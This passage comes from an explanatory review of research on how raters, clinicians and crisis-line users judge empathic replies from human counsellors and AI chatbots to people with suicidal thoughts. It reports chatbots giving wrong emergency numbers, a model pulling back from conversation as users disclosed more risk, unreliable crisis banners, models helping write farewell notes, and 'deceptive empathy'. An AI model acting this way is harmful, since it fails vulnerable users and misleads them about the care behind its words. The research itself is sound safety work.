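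Other comparisons found no such advantage. Royal (2003), in *Knowledge of Suicide Intervention Skills*, gave the SIRI-2 to 42 crisis-line volunteers, 30 members of the clergy and 26 graduate students in subjects other than counselling. She expected the volunteers to do significantly better than both other groups, but they did not. They did score higher than the students on a separate test of recognising when someone is in serious danger. Coohey and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory*, cite several studies in which SIRI scores did not improve after ASIST.

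Yet ASIST may help callers. Gould, Cross and colleagues, in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST)* (2013), used observers' records of 1,507 calls from suicidal people to 17 crisis centres. Callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. The observers noticed few differences in what the trained counsellors did, though their calls were longer. The training may have helped in a way that neither the SIRI nor the observers' checklist measures well, such as by making counsellors calmer when suicide comes up.

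These results matter because crisis protocols can explain the lower ratings only if trained responders write differently from other people. If training changes little in how people respond, or if many counsellors skip the required questions, raters may have little to mark down. The volunteers' lower ratings would then need another explanation.

### Whether readers really mark protocols down

None of the rating studies described so far compared the same reply with and without a question about suicide, which would be the most direct test of whether asking it lowers ratings. The Toronto experiments offer a little evidence that following a crisis protocol doesn't lower ratings, since raters scored the crisis-line volunteers about the same as selected laypeople. But the vignettes apparently involved no emergency, so the volunteers may not have used the protocol.

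Young and colleagues' result for suicidal thoughts is more relevant, because the reply their raters liked best drew on a crisis line's training materials. Following crisis training therefore doesn't have to make a reply less appealing. But one such reply isn't enough to tell whether raters liked the parts that came from the training or just thought it was well written.

*Competency-Based Training and Assessment of Listening Skills*, a randomised study of trainee helpline counsellors, gives stronger evidence that training can improve how outsiders rate people's listening. In the study, 71 trainees in four European countries took a simulated emergency call from an actor, either before or after a listening course. External raters scored recordings of the calls and gave the trained group significantly higher marks. But the raters used a standard form for assessing listening skills, and the course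 taught listening rather than safety assessment. Untrained readers could judge the compassion of a text differently.

Evidence from real calls suggests that warmth and safety assessment can go together. Observers using RAND's form score a single call both for empathy and for how fully the counsellor explored suicide risk. In a review of earlier research, Jaycox and colleagues describe a study in which observers found that empathy, respect and collaborative problem-solving were each associated with better results by the end of the call, but active listening alone was not. Callers can also find the same counsellor both warm and thorough about safety.

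Ratings from forms like RAND's could show whether counsellors who ask more about suicide get lower marks for empathy, but the marks would need to be reliable. When two observers scored the same 18 calls, their agreement on the counsellor's empathy was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They gave the same answer about whether the caller was currently thinking of suicide on 80% of the calls. Counsellors might also do more thorough assessments on harder calls, where it is more difficult to seem warm.

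An experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers could take several replies to a message that hints at suicide and make two versions of each, one with a direct question about suicide and one with a comforting sentence of the same length. They would randomly assign each rater to one version and tell half of each group that the reply came from a crisis line whose staff must ask everyone about suicide. If the version with the question scored lower only among raters who had not been told this, the lower score would reflect unfamiliarity with crisis work rather than dislike of the question.

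## How clinicians judge the same kind of reply

Clinicians know what a responder should ask someone who may be suicidal, so they are less likely than online raters to mistake a safety question for coldness. Therapists also rated chatbots' single answers to mental health questions above those of other therapists, which suggests that chatbots' high scores aren't due only to lay readers failing to recognise good practice. But clinicians found serious faults when they read whole counselling sessions or checked how chatbots replied to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts.

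### Fifteen risks in counselling sessions

The most detailed criticism comes from Brown University, where Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed seven peer counsellors from May 2023 to October 2024 for *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. The peers worked on an online support platform and, unlike most forum users, had training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question negative patterns of thought. They wrote instructions telling language models to act as CBT counsellors and tested them in 110 sessions, playing the client themselves. They met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong.

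The researchers also simulated 27 sessions using public transcripts of clients talking to human peers. They gave a model part of a conversation ending with a client's message and had it write the counsellor's next reply. Three licensed psychologists assessed the results. The project used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3, all at least two years old.

The researchers listed 15 ethical risks under five themes, based on the peers' and psychologists' comments. The risks persisted across different models and instructions.

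| Theme | What the practitioners objected to |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual understanding | Generic advice that ignores the client's life and experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Replies that dominate the conversation or reinforce the client's negative beliefs |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" |
| Unfair discrimination | Bias and cultural insensitivity towards marginalised groups |
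| Lack of safety and crisis management | Poor handling of suicidal feelings, and advice that only a well-informed client could correct |

The models kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". One psychologist complained of "oversimplified and irrelevant template advice". Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters liked templated replies but never read a whole session of them.

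"I understand" would be unremarkable from a human counsellor, but the practitioners object to it from a model because there is no feeling behind the words and a client may come to trust the model too much. Blind raters can't raise this objection or penalise an invented personal story, because they don't know whether a person or a model wrote the reply.

The list shows what kinds of failures occurred, but not how often. The researchers also judged the models by professional codes for licensed therapists, such as the American Psychological Association's. Many peer supporters would fall short of those codes too, so the list alone doesn't show that a person in distress would do better with a peer.

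### Human peers over a whole session

The same group compared models with peers directly in *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024). (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The three psychologists evaluated the 27 simulated sessions alongside the human-led sessions they came from. The final version of the paper came out in October 2026, but it covers the same models, which are now old.

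Neither the human peers nor the models did better overall. The peers picked up subtle cues, adapted CBT to the client's values and culture, and used small talk and stories from their own lives to build rapport. Their sessions often lost structure and focus as a result, and some of their self-disclosure was inappropriate. The models kept closer to CBT methods and explained more, but they lectured, imposed solutions and often failed to distinguish clinically important remarks from trivial ones. The researchers concluded that both sometimes departed from standard practice in ways that could harm a client.

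Length may help a single reply, but over a session, long replies left the client less opportunity to speak. The researchers argue that this gives the counsellor too much power over the conversation. A rater who reads only one reply cannot notice this problem because the exchange ends before the client can respond.

The simulation probably made the models look somewhat worse at collaborating. The clients were answering a human peer, so they couldn't correct the model when it misunderstood or respond when it asked a good question. Iftikhar and colleagues accepted this weakness to avoid exposing vulnerable people to an untested chatbot. The simulation can't explain the lecturing, because the models wrote those replies.

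### Therapists and users on the same answers

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) allows a proper comparison of expert and lay judgements because both groups rated the same texts. The researchers sampled 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a website where licensed therapists publicly answer questions about depression, anxiety, relationships and other problems. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, in versions available by late 2024. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers. Each person read two answers to each of three questions, and the researchers didn't mention AI until the ratings were complete.

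Both groups found the chatbots' answers clearer, more supportive, more respectful and better at answering the question, and they liked them more overall. The therapists also judged whether each answer was acceptable from a professional perspective, and they rated the chatbots higher on this too. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots do well only because lay readers lack the expertise to judge their answers.

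The therapists' ratings are less certain than the public's because therapists made only 23 comparisons for each model, while the public made 150. On average, therapists favoured all three chatbots on all six qualities, but only three of these 18 differences passed the strictest statistical threshold the researchers considered, all of them for Gemini. With so few therapists, about that many would be expected to pass even if therapists liked the chatbots as much as the public did.

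The human answers may also have been easy to beat. Wang and colleagues warn that therapists' posts on a public message board vary in quality and may not reflect how they treat their own patients. The chatbots' answers were longer, more varied in vocabulary and slightly more positive in tone, while the therapists' were easier to read and used the first person more often. The researchers also screened every answer for harmful content beforehand, so the raters saw no dangerous ones.

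Despite the high ratings, only about a quarter of the 23 therapists would recommend a chatbot to patients for general information. For the kind of advice a patient gets in therapy, one was somewhat likely to recommend a chatbot and 16 were extremely unlikely to. The public had similar reservations. Although more than 40% said they were likely to use a chatbot for mental health questions, 76% preferred to seek help from a human therapist.

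These answers are consistent because a rating covers one answer that the therapist has read, while a recommendation covers everything the chatbot might later write to a patient, including in a crisis. One therapist reported that several clients had "terrible experiences" when they sought help in a crisis and reached a chatbot. Another worried that chatbots miss safety concerns.

### Chatbots and messages about suicide

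Researchers usually test how chatbots handle suicide risk by sending them prepared messages and checking the replies against a list of what a good reply should contain. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested 29 chatbots with messages that suggested increasing risk, based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool. No chatbot met their criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 were rated inadequate.

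Pichowicz told the news service Science in Poland that the most common error was a wrong emergency number. Many chatbots gave American numbers to users who hadn't said where they were, and only slightly more than half gave the right local number once told the country. A lay rater would probably never check the number, but it could be the most important part of the reply for someone in danger. Emily Haroz, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scienceline that the test's prompts may not represent what people really write, though she found the results relevant.

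Chatbots also have trouble telling moderate risk from low or high risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies from 2021 to 2025. The largest was by McBain and colleagues, who also found that chatbots overrate replies on the SIRI-2. They put 30 questions about suicide, which experts had sorted by risk, to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each. All three models declined to answer the riskiest questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest, but the models didn't meaningfully distinguish the levels in between, where messages are ambiguous and a crisis responder's follow-up questions matter most.

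The review found better results for chatbots that developers built for crisis work. One team based its instructions to a version of GPT-4 on an established model of crisis intervention, and the chatbot did well on all six measures, including emotional support and safety. The failures of general chatbots may therefore be due more to how companies set them up than to the limits of language models.

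### Empathy without an invitation to continue

A study by UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, which trains therapists, shows that a chatbot can sound kind and still fall short of clinical guidelines. According to Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees role-played five fictional clients in July 2025 in chats with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and noted what the chatbot's reply contained before writing the next one.

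In 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. It gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in 41% of replies. It invited the client to keep talking in only 14%, and was about a sixth as likely to do so by the seventh disclosure as at the first. On the first turn, it named the risk about 85% of the time when the client mentioned past self-injury, but only about 27% of the time when the client mentioned past suicidal thoughts.

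Including a resource in 41% of replies is less worrying than it sounds, because that is nearly three replies in a conversation with seven disclosures, and a counsellor wouldn't repeat the same phone number every time either. The falling rate of invitations is more serious, because a person who has just admitted to an earlier attempt may take a kind reply that closes the subject as a sign to stop. The three compassion items from Toronto would hardly reflect this, since none of them covers whether the reply invites the person to continue.

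The researchers tested only one model, which was well behind the best commercial systems even in 2025, and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the disclosures. They chose this model because its training data and code are public, so others can look for the cause.

Experts also disagree about how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that it should say plainly, "I cannot help you—please seek professional help immediately." Sentio University counts it as a failure if the chatbot withdraws from the conversation. A checklist based on either view alone could penalise a chatbot that gives a crisis line's number and explains that it can't replace the line, but still offers to keep talking. Someone who reads that a chatbot "failed" a suicide test therefore needs to know which behaviour the test rewarded.

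### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

Some safeguards are separate from the text of the reply. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, can show a banner that links to the 988 Lifeline. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking. Their test covered many kinds of illness and included 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, made from seven scenarios, each with and without medical test results. They submitted each vignette in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex.

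The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario it appeared in all 16 responses, but in none after the researchers added normal test results, which have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal. It also appeared less reliably when the person's suicidal thoughts were more specific. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

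"Inverted" is a strong word for so few cases. The banner appeared for one of six vignettes with more specific thoughts and three of the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of the test results is better evidence that the banner was unreliable. But a missing banner didn't always mean bad advice. In that scenario, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours with or without the banner, and the physicians considered that acceptable.

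### Results for newer models

In simulated conversations, leading AI models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), published in August. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 of these conversations between dozens of models and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

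Most models were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, they urged the user to seek support and supplied what the user had asked for in the same reply. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to help without expressing concern. Checklists can miss the remaining problem, because a reply can earn credit for empathy and a crisis line while also doing something harmful.

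Mpathic, a company in Seattle, tested six major models with benchmarks that clinicians helped design. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported in May that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

Clinicians can't read 50,000 conversations, so researchers are trying to automate clinical judgement. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinically validated test that simulates conversations with users who may be suicidal and assesses how safely the chatbot responds. The test can be rerun whenever a company updates its model, which matters when results go out of date within months. But it measures only safety, so a chatbot could pass without making anyone feel better.

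### The limits of reading a transcript

Clinicians and lay readers largely agree that a chatbot's reply is supportive in tone. The therapists in the Sentio study recorded empathy in nearly every reply. The two groups differ over what a reply leaves out and how a conversation develops, partly because most lay raters have never had the chance to judge either.

An expert reader still can't see how the person reacted to the reply. Most of these studies had no real clients, since therapists played the part, software simulated it, or researchers wrote vignettes. A transcript from a real crisis would only partly help, because someone who stops writing after the chatbot gives them a crisis line's number may have called it or may have given up.

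Clinicians also cannot reliably predict who will come to harm. Elbarbary and colleagues cite research showing that predictions of suicidal behaviour based only on risk factors do slightly better than chance. An expert can judge from a reply whether the responder followed good practice, but the safety of the person receiving it also depends on things outside the text, such as whether a friend phones that evening.

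When the Brown practitioners labelled a reply "deceptive empathy", they could see that the model had written "I understand", but not whether the client believed it. Some people may feel betrayed when they remember that they are talking to a machine, while others may know it all along and still find the words comforting. Expertise may not help clinicians judge this, since the ratings by Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers were mostly closer to the recipients' own than the experts' ratings were.

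## What people who contacted a crisis line say helped

Researchers can learn what transcripts leave out by asking people who contacted a crisis line how the conversation went and how they have been since. These people value feeling understood and getting help with solving problems and staying safe. All the responders in this research were human, so it can't show how a chatbot would have done.

### Interviews with 437 suicidal callers

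Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults by phone, on average 13 days after they had called the Lifeline. The researchers chose 12 centres to represent the network's regions and range of centre sizes. Counsellors asked callers at the end of the call whether researchers could contact them, and interviewers from outside the centres conducted the interviews. Just over half of the callers had attempted suicide before, and about 42% had wanted to die more than to live when they called.

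Almost all callers (97.7%) said the call had helped, 71.7% "a lot" and 26.0% "a little". Three people said it had made things a little worse. When asked how far the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 88.1% answered "a lot" or "a little". Most of the others, 44 people, said they hadn't been at risk of acting on their thoughts. Excluding those 44, the share who answered "a lot" or "a little" is 98% (383 of 390).

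Yet 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again by the time of the interview. This was more common among those at greater risk when they called. Among callers who had been extremely likely to act on their thoughts, 51.6% had them again, compared with 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely to act. But callers at greater risk were about as likely as the others to say that the call had helped a lot.

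How researchers ask may affect how many people say a service helped. In an automated survey, only about two thirds of suicidal people who had used the Lifeline's online chat called it helpful. Gould and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect different users or different ways of collecting answers. People may also give more polite answers to a sympathetic interviewer than on a web form.

### What callers said their counsellors did

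The interviewers also asked callers how much the counsellor had done each of 12 things the Lifeline recommends. Callers answered from "not at all" (0) to "a lot" (3), and the researchers added up the answers to make three scales.

| Scale | What callers rated | Possible score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Made it comfortable to share concerns, helped explore feelings, empathised, took time to listen, did not seem distracted | 0–15 | 13.85 |
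| Problem-solving | Helped with the situation, treated the caller as a partner in finding ways to cope, empowered the caller | 0–9 | 7.08 |
| Safety assessment | Helped the caller talk about suicidal thoughts, understood the level of risk, found ways to stay safe, helped the caller connect with reasons for living | 0–12 | 9.57 |

Gould and colleagues used odds ratios to relate these scores to how callers fared. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For example, 76.6% of callers who had made a plan with the counsellor for any future suicidal crisis said that the call helped a lot, compared with 59.0% of those who had made no such plan:

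odds with a plan = 76.6 / 23.4 = 3.27

odds without a plan = 59.0 / 41.0 = 1.44

odds ratio = 3.27 / 1.44 = 2.27

The published odds ratio is 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. It comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences between centres and for whether the caller was Asian. (Only 42.9% of the 21 Asian callers said that the call helped a lot, compared with about 70% or more in the other groups.) Callers with a plan were 1.3 times as likely to say that the call helped a lot (76.6% compared with 59.0%), not 2.28 times as likely.

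For a scale, the odds ratio shows how much the odds are multiplied with each extra point:

| Odds ratio per point | Call helped a lot | Call stopped them a lot | Suicidal thoughts since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 2.09 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| Problem-solving | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Safety assessment | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.87 |

All nine results are statistically significant. The first two columns compare "a lot" with "a little", because too few callers gave a worse answer to analyse. In the last column, a figure below 1 means that callers who gave higher scores were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts again.

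### Why the three odds ratios can't be ranked

Connection has the largest odds ratio for "helped a lot", but this doesn't show that it is the most important of the three, because a point on one scale is not equivalent to a point on another. Few callers gave low scores, so the researchers merged the least common ones. On the connection scale they combined all scores from 0 to 12, which left four levels (12 or below, 13, 14 and 15). The other two scales kept eight levels each.

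Going from the lowest level to the highest therefore takes three steps for connection and seven for each of the others. The odds are multiplied at every step:

connection: 2.09³ ≈ 9

problem-solving: 1.73⁷ ≈ 46

safety assessment: 1.55⁷ ≈ 21

By this calculation, problem-solving ranks first and connection last. That ranking isn't sound either, because it assumes that every step matters equally, and the lowest connection level includes both a caller who scored 2 and one who scored 12. A fairer comparison would use the typical spread of scores on each merged scale, but the published standard deviations are for the scores before merging.

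Scores on the three scales were also correlated, at 0.71 between problem-solving and safety assessment and 0.56 between connection and each of the other two. A caller who felt cared for probably gave the counsellor high scores on all three scales. These results can't show how much empathy would achieve without practical help, or how much practical help would achieve without empathy.

### Other explanations for the callers' answers

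The same people rated both the counsellor and the result, so someone who was grateful for the call may have remembered everything about it favourably. Gould and colleagues reply that higher scores also went with fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards, which is less a matter of opinion. This supports their case but doesn't prove it, since a person who has felt suicidal again may remember the call less favourably.

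Whether a caller made a plan or got a referral is a more factual question, so gratitude should affect the answers less. Callers with a plan for a future crisis were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot and had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves. Neither that plan nor one for the hours after the call was related to whether suicidal thoughts came back. About half of the callers received referrals to mental health services, but these were not related to any of the three outcomes.

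The sample probably favours calls that went well. Counsellors did not approach anyone who needed emergency services, and they may have avoided asking callers who seemed unhappy. Of the 1,169 people they asked, 900 agreed to be contacted. The researchers interviewed 437 of the 620 eligible callers they selected.

Callers weren't randomly assigned to warmer or more thorough counsellors. People who were already less desperate may have been easier to connect with and also less likely to feel suicidal later. There was no comparison group of similar people who didn't call, so the 88.1% figure is based on callers' guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

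Much of the other research on crisis lines compares people before and after a conversation, which leaves similar doubts. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies and found that distress consistently fell among people who phoned or texted trained counsellors, though mainly in the short term. They call for randomised trials where feasible. Researchers could compare two ways of answering suicidal callers, since a trial that turned callers away would be hard to defend.

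### What observers heard on the phone

Researchers have also listened in on calls, which avoids relying on callers' memories. One such study, cited by Gould and colleagues, monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American helplines and analysed the outcomes of 1,431 crisis calls. These tended to go better when the counsellor showed empathy and respect, made good contact and worked with the caller on the problem. The researchers found no benefit from active listening alone, which usually means reflecting and restating what the caller says.

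Active listening differs from empathy because a counsellor can repeat a caller's words back without seeming to care about the caller. This matters for the rating studies because chatbots paraphrase in nearly every reply. If the result for phone calls also holds for text, paraphrasing could raise a reply's compassion rating without helping the recipient much.

The evidence on active listening is mixed. In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises* (2021), Cox, Wojcik and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it more beneficial than problem-solving, and suggest that its value depends on when counsellors use it. They analysed 269 online chats between suicidal adults and a Canadian crisis centre. Coders classed each chat as resolved or unresolved, mostly by whether the person's distress or suicidal thoughts had clearly eased, and classed everything the counsellor did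 as listening or problem-solving.

Resolved and unresolved chats both began with 84 to 88% listening and moved towards problem-solving. This shift continued to the end in resolved chats but slowed in unresolved ones. The researchers' fitted curve for unresolved chats eventually turns back towards listening, at about the 60th exchange. But these chats averaged only 30 exchanges, so very few can have lasted that long, and the reversal is less well supported than the slowing.

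Cox and colleagues think that listening first calms people and builds trust, which makes them readier to work on the problem. But the client's state may also affect what the counsellor does, since a counsellor whose client is still in despair after half an hour has good reason to stop making suggestions and go back to listening.

Monitoring studies also give mixed evidence on whether volunteers are less effective than paid staff. In the imminent-risk calls to the Lifeline, volunteers got callers to agree to a step towards safety less often. But Spahn and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 1,206 calls that found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups. Volunteers like those in the Toronto experiments may therefore help callers as much as professionals do, regardless of how their written replies are rated.

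### Counsellors whose texters felt better

Text services keep a full record of each conversation, so researchers can compare what counsellors wrote with how people said they felt afterwards. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) studied 80,885 conversations from an American crisis text service. After each one, the service asked the texter whether they felt better, the same or worse, and it got an answer for 15,555 (19%).

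From 113 counsellors with enough data, the researchers then compared the 40 who had the most "better" answers to the 40 who had the fewest. Success rates ranged from 66 to 86% in the first group and from 42 to 59% in the second. Both groups dealt with similar problems and chose from the queue in much the same way, so the more successful counsellors were not simply picking easier conversations.

To compare like with like, Althoff and colleagues looked at how counsellors replied when texters described their troubles in nearly identical words:

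| Counsellor's reply | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.8 words | 11.8 words |
| Checks understanding ("that sounds like…") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks or appreciates the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Reacts with surprise ("this sounds really awful") | 3.3% | 2.8% |

(Lengths are in tokens, which are roughly words.) All the differences were statistically significant except the one in surprised reactions. The more successful counsellors asked about suicide slightly more often at this early point, which counts against the idea that the question itself puts people off. They also got through the opening stages faster and spent more of the conversation on solving the problem.

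Their replies were less similar to other counsellors' replies and to the messages they were answering. They checked their understanding more often, but in their own words. This may help explain the mixed results for active listening, since restating what someone has said can either show understanding or merely echo them.

Luck must account for part of the gap between the two groups. Some counsellors had as few as 16 rated conversations, few enough that a counsellor with a true success rate of 62% could easily score 50% or 74%. Such chance variation would usually make real differences in style look smaller. A more serious limit is that four out of five texters never answered the survey. Suicide was the main issue in only 6% of conversations, so the results mostly concern other kinds of distress.

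A smaller study suggests that adding kind phrases is not enough. *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* (Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues, 2024) covers 314 text and chat conversations with an American child abuse hotline, whose users were mostly teenagers and young adults. The least successful conversations, judged by the users' own answers, tended to contain more rapport-building statements than the successful ones, though both were about the same length.

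Counsellors also wrote more vaguely in less successful conversations. They tended to write "I'm sorry to hear that", while in successful conversations they more often said what they were sorry about, as in "I am sorry to hear Mama is sick". Schwab-Reese and colleagues suggest that specific replies build trust faster, which leaves more time for the problem. Counsellors may also add more sympathy when they can tell that a conversation is going badly. The groups were too small for a statistical test.

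### Young adults who found crisis texting robotic

For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the lead researcher, a volunteer crisis text counsellor, interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Of these, 26 had used a crisis text service. They liked being able to write without being overheard and to think before sending a message, but many found the counsellors' replies generic.

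One participant compared the experience to an automated customer-service chatbot and said of the counsellors that "you could tell they were going through the motions". Another, who had texted about four times, said it went the same way every time. A third asked a counsellor not to suggest breathing exercises, which hadn't worked for him, but the counsellor suggested them anyway. Several felt counsellors offered resources too soon, before showing that they had understood.

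Some of these complaints fit the suspicion that crisis protocols can seem cold, and they come from people who sought help, not outside readers. But the participants objected to questions and advice that seemed scripted, not to being asked about suicide. Callers in Gould and colleagues' study gave the call more credit when the counsellor had helped them talk about suicidal thoughts and find ways to stay safe. A required question probably works better when the responder ties it to something the person has just said.

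The interviews also suggest that people notice a template when they see it repeatedly. Someone who returns to the same chatbot in a fourth crisis may therefore like its templated replies less than one-time raters do. However, nobody in this study compared humans with chatbots, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might avoid suggesting the same exercise again.

LaForge and colleagues describe the benefits as "hit or miss". Some participants felt calmer after texting, while others noticed little change. The researchers report that no participant said a text service had worsened their distress, but they also quote one who felt "slightly worse" after using one as a teenager. The participants volunteered through social media, community groups and an earlier survey, and 85% were LGBTQ+, so their views may not be typical of people who text crisis lines.

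Peer support had more mixed results in a Dutch study that Spahn and colleagues review. Of 106 people who used a moderated forum on a suicide prevention site, 35% felt better afterwards, 12% felt worse and 53% noticed no change. Some found other users' posts distressing. People who choose a forum may differ from those who contact a counsellor, so the study isn't a fair test of peers against trained responders.

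### How much of this a single reply can contain

The compassion that third-party raters measure matters to people seeking help. Callers who felt more connected to their counsellor did better on all three of Gould and colleagues' outcomes, and empathy predicted better calls when observers did the scoring. When other researchers asked Veterans Crisis Line users what had helped most, their answers included feeling cared about, listened to and understood, as well as getting a solution to the problem that had led them to call.

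A rater who sees one message could perhaps assess only four of the 12 things that callers rated in Gould and colleagues' study: whether the writer empathised, made it comfortable to share concerns, began to explore feelings and raised the subject of suicide. Taking time to listen and treating someone as a partner both need several turns. Only the caller can say whether the counsellor understood how much danger the caller was in, and even the caller may not be sure.

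Even most of a conversation is only a modest guide to whether the texter will feel better. Althoff and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict this from what counsellors wrote in the first 80% of each conversation. Given one conversation that helped and one that didn't, the model would rank the helpful one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the texters' own messages raised this to 71%.

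## Experiments in which the recipient judges the reply

People who contacted a crisis line could judge only human responders. To compare humans with chatbots, psychologists have asked participants to describe a difficulty of their own and rate the reply they get. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes two opposing effects in research of this kind and in the third-party studies. People rate AI-written text as more empathic, but they give lower ratings to text they believe is AI-written (the label penalty). The review also describes the paradox that people still prefer to receive empathy from a human, even when they have to wait for it.

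### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

In an early experiment, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, measured the effects of who wrote a reply and who the recipient was told had written it. Participants on Prolific described a complex situation they were dealing with and rated how strongly they felt six emotions about it. Some then received a reply from another participant, whom the researchers had asked to make the recipient feel understood. Others received a reply of about the same length from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers told each recipient that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, regardless of who had written it.

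Recipients rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. In cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reruns the analysis on the ratings of 455 recipients, Bing Chat's replies averaged 5.74 for feeling heard and the human replies 5.17, an effect size of about 0.41. But replies labelled as human averaged 5.81 and those labelled as AI 5.13, a difference of 0.68 points (d = 0.49).

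The two effects were independent, so the label cost Bing Chat's replies about as much as it cost the human ones. Adding them therefore gives a good estimate of how an AI reply with a true label compares with a human reply with a true label:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Effect of AI wording | Effect of AI label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| The reply captured what I said | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
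| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Wakslak told USC (2024) that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out", and they do for feeling heard. The label mattered least for whether the reply captured what the person had said, which recipients could check against their own account, and most for connection, which depends on having someone to connect with. By a rough calculation, only the difference of 0.37 is larger than chance would easily produce, and only slightly.

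Recipients also reported some unease when they believed an AI had written the reply. Those with a more positive attitude to AI lowered their ratings less, so this effect could shrink as people get used to chatbots.

Bing Chat's replies focused on emotional support, while the human writers gave more practical suggestions and talked more about their own lives. The AI replies were also repetitive. Five of the six that cjleelab prints in full open by saying that the situation sounds very difficult, stressful or frustrating, and four tell the person what they "deserve".

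Those six people had quite different problems. One had a partner recovering from serious injuries after a car hit her, and another couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or buy a new one. Among the first 16 people in the data, seven rated their sadness about their situation 6 or 7 out of 7, but the researchers had asked for people with a complex situation, not people in crisis.

### The same words under two labels

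Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how the stated author of a reply affects people's response to it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received a reply that was always written by an AI. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings.

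The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. It came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than from those that showed only understanding. This fits Yin and colleagues' results, where the label lowered accuracy ratings the least. A chatbot can plausibly work out what someone means, but it is hard to believe when it says "my heart aches for you".

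Some participants suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI, and they found the reply less empathic and supportive. An AI had in fact written the whole reply. The suspicion may have lowered their ratings, or a reply that read like a chatbot's may have both made them suspicious and appealed to them less.

An experiment on medical advice gives better evidence that AI help is enough to lower ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people were divided into three groups, which saw advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. They rated advice with the AI label as less empathic than advice with the human label (d = 0.27), and the mixed label lowered ratings by about as much (d = 0.26). A peer supporter who admits to using an AI draft may therefore seem no more empathic than if the AI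 had replied alone, a problem that Koko also faced.

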